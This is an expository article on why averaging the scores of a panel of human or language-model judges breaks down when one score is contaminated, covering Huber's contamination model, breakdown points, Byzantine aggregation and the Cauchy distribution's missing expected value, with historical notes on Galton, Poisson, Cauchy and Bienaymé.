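# Cauchy Contamination of Judge Scores: Why One Bad Rater Breaks the Mean and Not the Median

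## Judge panels, averages and contaminated scores

Cauchy contamination of judge scores is a failure of panels that grade by averaging. Several judges, human or machine, score the same item, but one score is unrelated to the item and comes from a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with tails so heavy that it has no expected value. The panel's average then has no expected value either, however many sound judges there are. The median, or middle score, stays within the range of the sound judges' scores as long as they are the majority. This is an old result, but it now matters in practice because developers routinely have language models grade the output of other language models and pool the grades of several such judges.

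A judge here is any person or language model that gives a numerical score to an item, such as an essay or a chatbot's answer. A panel is a group of N judges who score the same item without seeing one another's scores, and an aggregator is the rule that turns their N scores into one.

### From one judge to a panel

A single large model is an expensive judge and tends to favour its own writing. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere proposed a panel of smaller models to address both problems. They used Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which together cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo at the time. There was also some evidence of favouritism, as GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second when human voters had ranked it fourth.

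On questions with a known answer, each judge on this panel marked the answer correct or incorrect, and the majority won. The team averaged scores only on Chatbot Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline answer. Scores there ran from 1 to 5, and three judges often produced no clear majority. Later work tends to describe the panel as an averaging one. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), for instance, defines it by the arithmetic mean, which is only partly right.

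The panel did well under both rules. On Natural Questions, one of the question-answering sets, its agreement with human annotators was 0.763 by Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. GPT-4 scored 0.627, but part of that gap was due to the prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. On Chatbot Arena Hard, the ranking from the panel's averaged scores correlated with the human ranking at 0.917, against 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for the best single member of the panel. The evidence for the mean in particular is weaker than the evidence for the panel, because it comes from one setting, and a majority vote there, with the mean only as a fallback, ranked the models in the same order.

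Evaluators still have no standard way to combine judges' scores. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) settles yes-or-no verdicts by a majority of three judges. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses the mean of three, on the grounds that the judges agreed too closely for the median to offer a clear advantage. That reason holds only as long as the judges keep agreeing. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three, but drops any judge whose maker also built the model under test and averages the remaining two. The usual median of two scores is the same as their mean, so any protection the median gave is lost in those cases.

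### An example and some definitions

Suppose three reliable judges score a chatbot's answer from 0 to 4, the range used in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of rated answers. In that dataset, a helpfulness score of 0 means the answer missed the point completely, and a 4 means it was extremely helpful. Suppose also that the true score is 2.5 and the judges give 2.3, 2.4 and 2.8.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of judges, or 7.5 / 3 = 2.5, which happens to be exactly right. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted in ascending order, here 2.4. The sorted scores are called the order statistics of the sample. When the number of judges is even, the usual convention is to take the midpoint of the middle two scores.

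Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, present the median and the mean as ways to find the value closest to all the judges' scores at once, with different definitions of "close". The median minimises the sum of the distances to the scores, which in the example is 0.5 at the median (2.4) and 0.6 at the mean (2.5). The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances, which is 0.14 at 2.5 and 0.17 at 2.4. Squaring causes most of the trouble with the mean because it makes a distant score count for much more than a near one.

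Dietrich and List also point out that a mean makes sense only if the steps on the scale are equal, while a median needs only an order from worse to better. With equal steps, going from 1 to 2 on helpfulness is worth as much as going from 3 to 4. Verbal descriptions of the levels do not guarantee equal steps.

When a judge's scores vary by chance, the expected value of a score is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A judge who gives 2 or 3 with equal probability has an expected score of 2.5. A judge is unbiased if the expected score equals the true score, so this judge is unbiased if the true score is 2.5, even though each individual score is off by 0.5. Variance is the expected squared distance from the expected value, here 0.5² = 0.25, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5.

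Evaluators often grade an aggregator over many items by its root mean squared error (RMSE). They square the gap between the aggregate and the reference score on each item, average the squares, and take the square root. An aggregator that misses by 0.1 on three items and by 2 on a fourth has an RMSE of about 1.0, nearly all of it from the fourth item.

### What averaging buys

If a second judge also gives 2 or 3 at random, independently of the first, the four equally likely pairs of scores have averages of 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3. The expected value is still 2.5, but the variance halves, from 0.25 to 0.125.

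This holds for any number of judges. If N independent, unbiased judges each have variance σ², then

Var(mean) = (σ² + σ² + … + σ²) / N² = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N.

The derivation uses two facts. Dividing a random quantity by N divides its variance by N², and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Acharya and colleagues prove the same result for judges who score several attributes at once. The typical error, measured by the standard deviation, shrinks more slowly, as σ/√N, so it takes four judges to halve it and sixteen to quarter it. Still, a few cheap, noisy judges can match one expensive, careful judge, and nobody has to know which of them is best.

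The benefit of averaging depends on three conditions. First, the judges must not share a bias. If every judge scores 0.3 too high, the mean is also 0.3 too high at any N. Second, their errors must be independent, and judges that never see one another's answers can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Third, the variance σ² must be finite, which is always true on a bounded scale but not for Cauchy-distributed scores.

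### Galton and the cranks

In February 1907, the statistician Francis Galton objected to averaging in a letter to *Nature* titled "One Vote, One Value". He considered a jury setting damages and a council deciding on a sum of money, where every member has an equal voice and each may propose a different figure. Galton thought the average was plainly wrong for this, since it would give "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". The further an estimate lies from the rest, the more it pulls the average.

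He recommended the middlemost estimate for reasons as much political as statistical. Equal numbers of voters think it too high and too low, whereas a majority thinks any other estimate is too high or thinks it is too low. He also wrote out a procedure for a jury of twelve. The jurors discuss the case, each independently writes a figure on a slip of paper, the foreman puts the slips in order, and the verdict is the average of the sixth and seventh figures.

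Galton's biographer Karl Pearson, in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, thought him surely right about juries. But in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Pearson also recorded the standing complaint that the median has a larger "probable error" than the mean, meaning that it varies more from sample to sample. This had discouraged its use on carefully recorded observations. Levy and Peart (2002), in *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation*, read the letter and a second paper of the same year as discussing how voting relates to robust estimation, the search for estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad.

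The second of those two papers, a week after the first, is the famous one. Visitors to a cattle show had paid sixpence each to guess the dressed weight of an ox, and Galton reported that the median of 787 guesses came within 9 lb of the truth. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found slips in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 lb, the median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean was 1,197 lb. On Galton's own data the rule he opposed was exactly right and the rule he favoured missed by 11 lb. (The three judges above behave the same way, with a perfect mean and a median that is off by 0.1.)

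This weakens Galton's case for the median less than it might seem, because his panel was nearly clean and the mean is hard to beat on a clean panel. He believed that the sixpenny fee had kept practical jokers away, and he had removed 13 defective or illegible cards before he started. Dietrich and List imagine competitors who guess that the ox weighs a million pounds. Replacing one ordinary card with such a guess would have raised the mean by about 1,270 lb, more than the weight of the ox, but shifted the median by at most one place in the sorted list.

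Galton (1907) made a similar point in a follow-up letter that March, writing that removing any one value moves the median by only half a place but may change the mean of a small series a great deal. Removing the 2.8 in the example lowers the median from 2.4 to 2.35 and the mean from 2.5 to 2.35. Half a place is a distance in the ordering, so how far the median moves on the scale depends on how close the neighbouring scores are, and they are close when the judges roughly agree.

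### Huber's contamination model

On a panel of language models, an outlying score often comes from a software fault rather than from a strange opinion like that of Galton's crank. A parser, the small program that extracts the number from a model's text, may record a 0 when the text is malformed or the model has refused to answer. If that happens to the third judge in the example, the scores become 2.3, 2.4 and 0. The mean falls to 1.57 and the median to 2.3.

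The statistician Peter Huber gave the standard description of such data in 1964. Each score comes from a clean distribution P with probability 1 − α, and from some other distribution Q with probability α:

score ~ (1 − α)P + αQ.

The contamination rate α is the probability that a judge's score on an item is drawn from Q, independently for each judge and item. A score drawn from Q may have no connection to the item. Otherwise, the score is the true one plus some ordinary error. The formula therefore describes a judge who is usually fine but occasionally gives a worthless score, rather than one who is always slightly off.

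Huber assumed that the clean part, P, was normally distributed. In the version that Acharya and colleagues wrote for language-model judges, P needs only a finite variance and an expected value equal to the true score. Q can be any distribution. It can put all its weight on 0, as with the failed parser, on the top of the scale, as with a judge that flatters every answer, or on the mirror image of the true score, such as 1.5 in place of 2.5. It can also be a Cauchy distribution, which Acharya and colleagues use to represent a parser that produces arbitrarily large numbers. Because Q is unrestricted, a guarantee proved under the model doesn't depend on predicting how a judge will fail, but it must cover the worst possible Q, including one chosen by an attacker.

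The aggregator receives N numbers and no label on the bad ones. Some are easy to detect. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine judges, keeps a judge on the panel only if more than 70% of its scores are valid, and drops an item if any remaining judge's score for it is missing, unreadable or out of range. A filter like this catches a score of 900 on a scale that ends at 4, but it can't catch a 0 produced by the parser, because 0 is a valid score.

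A larger panel is also more likely to contain a contaminated score. If judges' scores are contaminated independently, the chance that at least one of N scores is bad is 1 − (1 − α)^N. Acharya and colleagues found that parsing failed 3.4% of the time on average across 13 judges on HelpSteer 3, a successor to HelpSteer2. At that rate, the chance of at least one bad score per item is about 10% for a panel of three and about 32% for a panel of eleven, the size *VoirDire* uses for numerical scores. A bad score has less weight in the larger panel's mean, 1/11 instead of 1/3, but whether that dilution is enough depends on how large the score can be.

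## How a single score can move the mean without limit

If one of N judges changes a score by Δ and the others change nothing, the panel's mean changes by Δ/N. The judges in the example gave 2.3, 2.4 and 2.8, with a mean of 2.5. If the first score becomes 1000, the mean becomes (1000 + 2.4 + 2.8) / 3, or about 335. The other two judges still agree to within 0.4, but the mean now depends almost entirely on the first score. The effect is the same whether the 1000 came from a typing error, a broken parser or deliberate manipulation.

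One judge on a panel of N can shift the mean by any amount s by changing a score by N × s. A judge who knows the other scores can also choose the resulting mean. For the mean to equal u, the last score must be Nu minus the sum of the others. If the other two judges give 2.4 and 2.8, a score of 6.8 makes the mean 4, and a score of −5.2 makes it 0. Both scores fall outside the 0-to-4 scale, so a range check would reject them. The classical results on the mean concern panels without such a check, where a score can be any number.

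### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point. As Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, recount, Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave a simpler version for finite samples. Take the scores x that a panel actually gave, let an attacker replace up to k of them with any numbers at all, and see how far the aggregate can move. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/N at which there is no limit:

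breakdown point of T = (1/N) × min{k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞}.

Here T is the aggregator, y is any set of scores that differs from x in at most k places, and "sup" is the upper limit of the distance over all such y. Changing one score (k = 1) is enough to move the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/N, compared with about one half for the median.

Other sources define the breakdown point differently. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use the largest fraction of bad scores that the aggregator tolerates, which is 0 for the mean. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) considers an attacker who adds a score instead of replacing one, which gives 1/(N + 1). For a panel of three, the mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/3, 0 or 1/4, depending on the source. *Robustness of deepest projection regression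 functional* (2018) gives the mean's breakdown point as "1/n (or 0%)", where 0% is the limit for large samples.

These figures all describe the same fact, which is that one judge is enough to break the mean. The 1/3 is easy to misread as meaning that the mean can tolerate bad scores from anything short of a third of the panel. The drop to 1/11 in a panel of eleven doesn't make the larger panel more fragile, because the number of judges needed is still one.

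A high breakdown point isn't enough to make an aggregator good. A rule that returns 2.5 for every item, whatever scores the judges give, has a breakdown point of 1 and is useless. Breakdown points are only worth comparing between rules that respond to the scores.

Not all statisticians agree that "without limit" is the right test. Davies and Gather defend it because replacing infinity with some large number would make the definition less simple. They compare it to differentiation, which also takes a limit to describe what happens over small but finite steps. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical measure "very pessimistic" and propose asking what fraction of the data someone must change to move the result by a prescribed amount η.

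The threshold breakdown point seems better suited to a judge panel, where an error of 1 on a five-level scale is bad enough even though it is finite. For the mean, though, it gives the same result as the older measure. One unrestricted score can move the mean by any amount, so the threshold breakdown point is 1/N for every η. The mean only looks better under the threshold measure if something limits how far a score can go.

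### Weighted averages

Giving less weight to judges with a poor record does not solve the problem. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) showed this in a different setting, where many machines train one model together. Each machine, or worker, estimates a gradient, a vector that indicates how to adjust the model's parameters, and a central server combines the vectors, usually by averaging them. Some workers may be Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that can behave arbitrarily.

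Suppose the server uses a linear rule, which multiplies each worker's vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

with no weight equal to zero. The lemma states that a single Byzantine worker can make F equal any vector U. The proof takes one line. Worker n submits

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

and when the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything cancels except U.

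A score is a vector with one component, so the lemma also covers judge panels. Suppose a panel has three judges with weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the third is unreliable. If the first two give 2.3 and 2.4, the third must give 78.85 to bring the panel's score to 10. With equal weights, 25.3 would be enough. The third judge needs a larger number when the weight is low, but can still move the panel's score to any value if any number is allowed.

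Giving the faulty judge a weight of zero would solve the problem, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first have to know which worker is Byzantine. This is harder in Huber's model, because a judge who is sound on one item may be faulty on the next.

The lemma assumes a more powerful attacker than a judging panel would face. Byzantine workers in this model know the server's rule and everybody else's vectors, whereas judges don't see one another's scores and so can't steer the result to exactly 10. But if the other two scores are between 0 and 4, a blind score of 78.85 still puts the weighted average between about 7.9 and 11.5, above both of them.

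The lemma also assumes that the weights are fixed before the scores arrive. It doesn't apply to the median, because which score the median uses depends on the scores themselves. But a rule can depend on the scores and still fail. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a rule that selects the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. It tolerates one Byzantine worker, but two can defeat it by colluding.

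With single scores, the rule amounts to picking the score nearest the mean. Suppose two colluding judges join the three in the example. One gives a score of 1000, which pulls the mean far from the sound scores. The other gives 251.875, which is exactly the mean of all five scores, so the rule selects it.

### Bias under random contamination

In the examples so far, somebody chose the bad score, and it was certain to be on the panel. Acharya and colleagues prove a version for Huber's model, where scores are contaminated at random. Judge i's score is contaminated with probability αᵢ. Clean scores have expected value y*, the true score, and contaminated scores come from a distribution Qᵢ with expected value μᵢ. The proposition requires each Qᵢ to have a finite first moment, meaning that μᵢ exists and is finite.

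The expected score of judge i is then

(1 − αᵢ)y* + αᵢμᵢ = y* + αᵢ(μᵢ − y*).

Averaging over the panel gives

E[mean] = y* + (1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y*).

The last term is the bias of the panel's mean. Each judge contributes the fault's frequency times its average size, divided by N. The formula holds even if the judges aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

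Suppose the true score is 2.5 and one judge of three has a parser that returns 0 on 3.4% of items, the average failure rate on HelpSteer 3. This biases the panel's mean by 0.034 × (0 − 2.5) / 3, or about −0.03, which hardly anyone would notice.

To show that the bias can nevertheless be as large as anyone likes, the proof picks an arbitrary number B and one judge with a positive contamination rate α. It leaves the other judges unbiased and lets this judge's contaminated score always be y* + NB/α. The bias is then

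(1/N) × α × (NB/α) = B.

Since B was arbitrary, no bound can hold for every Q if it depends only on the contamination rate, the panel size, the number of attributes scored and the spread of the clean scores.

If one judge on a panel of three gives a bad score on 3.4% of items (α = 0.034), that score has to be 3 / 0.034 ≈ 88.2 above the true score, at about 90.7, to bias the panel's mean by 1. The panel's mean is then about 29.4 too high on those items, which averages to 1 over all items. The judge is fine on the other 96.6%, so an evaluator who looked at only a few items would probably see nothing wrong.

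The bias is unbounded over the whole class of possible distributions Q, but any particular Q with a finite expected value gives a finite bias, as the parser that returns 0 did. Acharya and colleagues blur this distinction in their abstract when they write that averaging has unbounded bias whenever a single judge fails in an "LLM-typical" way. Their examples, such as the failed parser and the flattering judge, produce scores within the scale, so the formula gives a modest bias. The proposition does establish that knowing the contamination rate, however low, is not enough to bound the mean's bias unless one also knows how large the bad scores can be.

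Bias is also only part of the error. If a contaminated score is equally likely to be 1000 above or 1000 below the true score, μ equals y* and the bias is zero, but each such score still shifts the mean of three judges by about 333. The formula doesn't apply to Cauchy-distributed scores, because μ doesn't exist for them.

### Does a larger panel help?

In the workshop version of their paper, Acharya and colleagues conclude that "a larger jury cannot help". This follows from the proof only if the bad score gets more extreme as the panel grows, because the distance NB/α contains a factor of N that cancels the 1/N from averaging. If the bad score stays fixed, the outcome depends on how many judges might give one. The table shows the results for a true score of 2.5 and a contamination rate of 3.4%.

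| Judges on the panel | Bad score one faulty judge needs for a bias of 1 | Bias if one judge is faulty and the bad score is 90.7 | Bias if every judge is faulty at the same rate and the bad score is 90.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 326 | 0.27 | 3.00 |
| 101 | 2,973 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

An attacker who can submit any score can offset the effect of adding judges without knowing how many there are, because a large enough score will work on any panel someone could afford to run. A software fault, however, doesn't scale with the number of judges. If a parser error produces a score of 1000 on a panel of three, there is no reason to expect it to produce 3,667 on a panel of eleven, which is roughly what it would take to move the mean as far.

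The effect of one bad score of fixed size therefore shrinks as 1/N, faster than ordinary noise, which shrinks as 1/√N. Suppose the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and one judge's score is 2.5 too low, as when a parser returns 0 for an answer that deserves 2.5. With 25 judges, the bad score lowers the mean by 0.1, which is also the typical error of a clean panel of that size. On larger panels, the bad score matters less than the noise. But if 1000 replaces a score of 2.3, the panel needs 9,977 judges to bring the shift down to 0.1, which is impractical.

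Ke and Avella Medina express the same point as a threshold on the fraction of judges an attacker must corrupt. If no score can change by more than L, changing k of the N scores moves the mean by at most kL/N, so moving it by η requires changing at least a fraction η/L of the scores. With L = 10 and η = 1, that is one judge on a panel of 10, or ten on a panel of 100. A larger panel protects the mean in this case, provided that the attacker can't corrupt more judges as the panel grows.

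That proviso often fails for accidental faults, because each new judge may also give bad scores. If all the judges have the same contamination rate α and the same average bad score μ, the bias is α(μ − y*), which does not depend on N. Acharya and colleagues simulated this with a contamination rate of 30% and bad scores 10 points above the truth on each of five attributes. As the panel grew, the mean's error levelled off above zero. The formula gives a bias of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on each attribute. Adding judges to such a panel removes the noise but reduces the bias only if the new judges fail less often, or less badly, than the existing ones.

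## The Cauchy distribution and its missing expected value

Cauchy-distributed scores fall outside the bias formula because they have no expected value. The standard Cauchy distribution has the density

f(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²)),

a symmetric, bell-shaped curve with its peak at 0. Integrating the density gives the distribution function, which is the probability of a value no greater than x:

F(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π.

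The distribution is symmetric about 0, so its median is 0. Since arctan(1) = π/4, F(1) = 3/4 and, by symmetry, F(−1) = 1/4. The quartiles are therefore −1 and 1, and half of all values lie between them.

Multiplying a standard Cauchy value by a positive number γ and adding x₀ gives a Cauchy distribution with location x₀ and scale γ. Its density is

f(x) = 1 / (πγ[1 + ((x − x₀)/γ)²]),

its median is x₀ and its quartiles are x₀ − γ and x₀ + γ. Suppose a judge's scores follow a Cauchy distribution with location 2.5, the true score in the earlier example, and scale 1. Half of the scores fall between 1.5 and 3.5, and about 69% fall somewhere on the 0-to-4 scale. An evaluator who checked a handful of them might well take this for a careless judge rather than a broken one.

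### Two ways to get a Cauchy distribution

A person stands one metre from an infinitely long, straight wall and points a laser at it, with every angle between −90° and 90° from the perpendicular equally likely. At angle θ, the beam hits the wall at position tan θ, measured in metres from the nearest point. The position is at most x when θ is at most arctan(x), which has probability 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, the Cauchy distribution function.

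An angle of 45° gives a distance of 1 metre, 84.3° gives 10 metres and 89.4° gives 100 metres. Extreme distances are fairly common because any direction nearly parallel to the wall produces one.

The second way is to divide one normally distributed value by another, where the two are independent, centred on zero and equally spread out. We can plot each pair as a point, with the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical. The points are distributed the same way in every direction around the origin, so the line from the origin through a point has a uniformly random angle. The ratio is the tangent of that angle, as with the laser.

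Here an extreme value usually comes from a denominator close to zero rather than a large numerator. Software can produce a similar pattern if it rescales scores by dividing them by a noisy estimate that is sometimes close to zero.

### How heavy the tails are

The table gives the probability that a value lies further from 0 than a given distance, in either direction.

| Distance from 0 | Standard Cauchy | Standard normal |
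|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 100 | 0.64% | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |

The comparison is a little unfair because the standard normal distribution is narrower, with quartiles of about ±0.67 rather than the Cauchy's ±1. Rescaling the normal distribution so that its quartiles are also ±1 raises the first figure to 4.3%, but the second only to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

For large x, the probability that a standard Cauchy variable falls more than x from its center is close to 2/(πx). Values more than ten times as far out are therefore only about ten times as rare, and the average fails because extreme values remain this likely.

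### Why the expected value does not exist

The expected value of a continuous quantity is the integral of each possible value times its density. For the integral to give a definite number, the positive and negative values must each contribute a finite amount, which means that the expected absolute value must be finite. For the standard Cauchy distribution, the contribution to the expected absolute value from the range between −R and R is

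∫ |x| f(x) dx = (2/π) ∫₀ᴿ x/(1 + x²) dx = ln(1 + R²)/π.

The integral is about 1.5 at R = 10, 4.4 at R = 1000 and 8.8 at R = 1,000,000. It grows slowly but without limit, because ln(1 + R²) eventually exceeds any number. Each tenfold increase in R adds about 1.47, because the new values are about ten times as large as those added by the previous tenfold increase and about a tenth as likely. For the standard normal distribution, the same integral levels off at 0.80.

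It is tempting to answer that the distribution is symmetric, so the two sides should cancel and leave an expected value of 0. They do cancel if the integral runs from −R to R and R then goes to infinity. But if it runs from −R to 2R, the result is

(1/2π) ln[(1 + 4R²)/(1 + R²)],

which tends to ln(2)/π, or about 0.22. With an upper limit of cR, it tends to ln(c)/π, so a suitable c gives any answer at all. An upper limit of about 23R, for example, makes the "expected value" 1. Mathematicians call the result of the symmetric choice, 0, the principal value. It correctly identifies the centre of the distribution, but it isn't an expected value, and averages of Cauchy scores don't settle down to it.

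A Cauchy score has an undefined expected value because its positive half contributes +∞ and its negative half −∞, and the sum of the two has no meaning. The absolute value of a Cauchy score has an infinite expected value instead, because all the contributions are positive and add up without limit. Unbounded scores alone don't make an expected value undefined or infinite. The normal distribution is also unbounded, yet its expected value is finite.

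A judge with Cauchy-distributed scores is neither biased nor unbiased, because there is no expected score to compare with the true one. The variance is undefined for the same reason. This differs from having an infinite expected score, which would make the judge biased upwards.

### Averaging changes nothing

The average of n independent standard Cauchy values has exactly the same distribution as one of them. The usual proof relies on the characteristic function, φ(t), which is the expected value of e^(itX), where i is the square root of −1 and t is any real number. It always exists, even for the Cauchy distribution, because e^(itX) has an absolute value of 1 however large X is. For the standard Cauchy distribution,

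φ(t) = e^(−|t|).

This is easiest to check backwards, by recovering the density from the characteristic function:

f(x) = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) cos(tx) dt = 1 / (π(1 + x²)).

Two rules are needed for the average. Dividing a value by n turns φ(t) into φ(t/n), and adding independent values multiplies their characteristic functions. The characteristic function of the average is therefore

[φ(t/n)]ⁿ = [e^(−|t|/n)]ⁿ = e^(−|t|).

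The n cancels, and since no two distributions share a characteristic function, the average is again standard Cauchy. The standard normal distribution has characteristic function e^(−t²/2), and the same steps give e^(−t²/(2n)), the characteristic function of a normal distribution with variance 1/n. Averaging reduces the variance here because squaring t/n puts n² in the denominator, and only one factor of n cancels.

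The average of a million standard Cauchy values has a 6.3% chance of being more than 10 away from the centre, the same chance as a single value. By contrast, the average of a million standard normal values has a typical error of 0.001.

Weights don't help either. If judges with the same location have scales γ₁, …, γₙ, and the weights w₁, …, wₙ are positive or zero and add up to 1, the weighted average is Cauchy-distributed with scale w₁γ₁ + … + wₙγₙ. This can't be smaller than the smallest γ. The best weighted average of such a panel gives all the weight to its most precise judge, and if the judges are equally precise, all weightings are equally bad. (A panel on which only some judges give Cauchy scores behaves differently, although its mean has no expected value either.)

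### The law of large numbers

By the strong law of large numbers, the average of more and more values converges to their expected value if the values are independent, come from the same distribution and have a finite expected absolute value. Cauchy values can meet the first two conditions but never the third.

The law of large numbers doesn't require a finite variance, so the lack of one doesn't explain why the law fails here. A family of distributions that Cauchy considered in *Sur les résultats moyens d'observations de même nature* (1853) shows the difference between lacking a finite variance and lacking an expected value. Their characteristic functions are e^(−c|t|^N), where c sets the scale and N can be any number above 0 and up to 2. By the same calculation as before, the average of n values is n^(1/N − 1) times as spread out as a single value.

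With N = 2, the distribution is normal and the spread of the average of n values shrinks as 1/√n. With N = 1.5, the variance is infinite but the expected value exists, and the spread shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight judges rather than four. With N = 1, the Cauchy distribution, averaging does not reduce the spread. Below N = 1, averaging increases it. With N = 0.5, the average of two values is twice as spread out as either of them.

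Averaging a million Cauchy values is no better than taking one, even though each has only a millionth of the weight, because a larger sample is also likely to contain a larger extreme. Among n standard Cauchy values, the expected number that lie further than n from 0 is about n × 2/(πn) = 2/π, or 0.64, whatever n is. A single value of that size moves the average by more than 1. The chance that a large sample contains at least one is about 47%, and adding more values doesn't reduce it. The attacker in the previous section had to increase the bad score in proportion to the size of the panel to keep the same effect, but with Cauchy scores the extremes grow in that proportion by chance.

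The running average, updated as each value arrives, shows the effect. It drifts slowly towards 0 for long stretches, until one extreme value moves it far away. Suppose the first 1,000 values average 0.2 and the next value is 3,000. The running average jumps to 3.2, and if the next 1,000 values average about 0, it falls only to 1.6.

Such jumps get rarer but never stop. The nth value moves the running average by more than 1 with probability about 2/(πn). Adding up these probabilities gives about 1.5 expected jumps between the 1,000th and 10,000th values, and another 1.5 between the millionth and ten-millionth.

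Cutting off the tails of a Cauchy distribution makes sample averages more stable only if the cut-off is low enough for the sample to reach it, as the ends of a 0-to-4 scale would be. Any computer simulation has a cut-off, because there is a largest number that a computer can store, but that limit is too high to help. For example, a standard Cauchy distribution cut off at ±10¹⁰⁰ has an expected value of 0 and a finite variance, and the law of large numbers applies to it. But for any sample that anyone could collect, the averages vary just as much as they would without the cut-off.

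### Poisson, Cauchy and Bienaymé

The Cauchy curve is older than its use in statistics. According to the biographical note *Agnesi, Maria Gaetana (1718–1799)*, the mathematician Maria Agnesi studied the curve y = a³/(x² + a²), which has the shape of the standard Cauchy density when a = 1. Its English name, the "witch of Agnesi", is apparently a mistranslation.

Siméon Denis Poisson first used the Cauchy distribution as a counterexample. In 1810, Pierre-Simon Laplace had announced that the average of many errors of observation is approximately normally distributed, almost regardless of how the individual errors are distributed. Poisson set out to clarify the argument in *Sur la Probabilité des résultats moyens des Observations* (1824), where he worked through examples with uniform errors, normal errors, and errors with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). In the third example, he found that the average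 error has the same probability of falling between given limits however many observations there are.

Poisson then put the example aside. According to Hans Fischer's *The Central Limit Theorem from Laplace to Cauchy*, a chapter of his history of Laplace's result, Poisson argued that real errors of observation are always bounded, so densities that fall off this slowly don't occur in practice. People still raise the same objection about judges who score on a fixed scale.

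Cauchy reached the result about thirty years later. Bru (2005), in *Poisson, the Probability Calculus, and Public Education*, reports that the mathematician Paul Lévy proposed the name and later blamed George Pólya for the mistaken attribution. Roldán-Casas (2021), in *El reconocimiento del mérito científico a través de la historia*, calls the name an example of Stigler's law, which holds that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer.

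Cauchy came to the distribution through a dispute about least squares, the method of choosing the estimate with the smallest sum of squared errors. For repeated measurements of one quantity, that estimate is the mean. In July 1853, Irénée-Jules Bienaymé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that least squares was superior to a method of Cauchy's. He relied on Laplace's claim that least squares was best whatever the distribution of the errors. *Augustin-Louis Cauchy*, a guide to Cauchy's papers on the subject, suggests that Bienaymé also feared for his own research, which depended on Laplace's.

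Cauchy replied on 8 August by asking which error distributions make the same estimate the most likely to fall within any given distance of the truth, whatever that distance is. His answer was the family with characteristic functions e^(−c|t|^N). The best estimate is the least-squares estimate when N = 2, but it can be completely different when N = 1. In that case, if several equations contain the same unknown with different coefficients, the best estimate uses only the equation with the largest coefficient, much as the best weighted average of judges with Cauchy errors uses only one judge. A week later, in *Sur la probabilité des erreurs qui affectent des résultats moyens d'observations*, he gave the general formula [φ(t/n)]ⁿ for the characteristic function of an average.

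Fischer sees a change in mathematics in how Poisson and Cauchy treated the example. Poisson considered it a curiosity without practical importance, but Cauchy used it to show the limits of a theorem, whether or not such errors ever occurred.

Bienaymé answered later that month in *Considérations à l'appui de la découverte de Laplace*. He accepted the mathematics, credited Poisson with it and agreed that the average of 1,000 such observations is as dangerous as a single one. But he thought it obvious that Laplace had meant only errors with a finite mean square. He added that no ordinary instrument maker would sell an instrument whose errors had an infinite mean square.

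To show how quickly a user would notice the fault, Bienaymé calculated that one error in ten would be larger than 6.3 times the scale. The odds of seeing at least one such error are about 2 to 1 in ten observations and more than 7 to 1 in twenty.

These odds are correct and apply equally to a judge. Anyone who reads twenty scores from a Cauchy judge will probably see an absurd one. But Bienaymé assumed, and insisted, that an observer examines the data before averaging them. When a program averages thousands of scores and reports only the result, nobody may see the absurd one.

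## What one Cauchy judge does to the panel's mean

If every judge on a panel gives Cauchy scores, averaging them doesn't reduce the noise. A panel is more likely to have one such judge among several sound ones. Averaging then helps, because it divides the bad score by N, the number of judges, but the mean still has no expected value.

Let X be the Cauchy score, S the sum of the other N − 1 scores, and M = (X + S)/N the panel's mean. Each of the other scores has a finite expected absolute value, as any score on a 0-to-4 scale does, so E|S| is also finite. Since X = NM − S,

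|X| ≤ N|M| + |S|.

Taking expected values and rearranging gives

E|M| ≥ (E|X| − E|S|) / N.

E|X| is infinite and E|S| is finite, so E|M| is infinite for every N. If the panel's mean had an expected value, X would be the difference between two quantities with expected values, so it would have one too.

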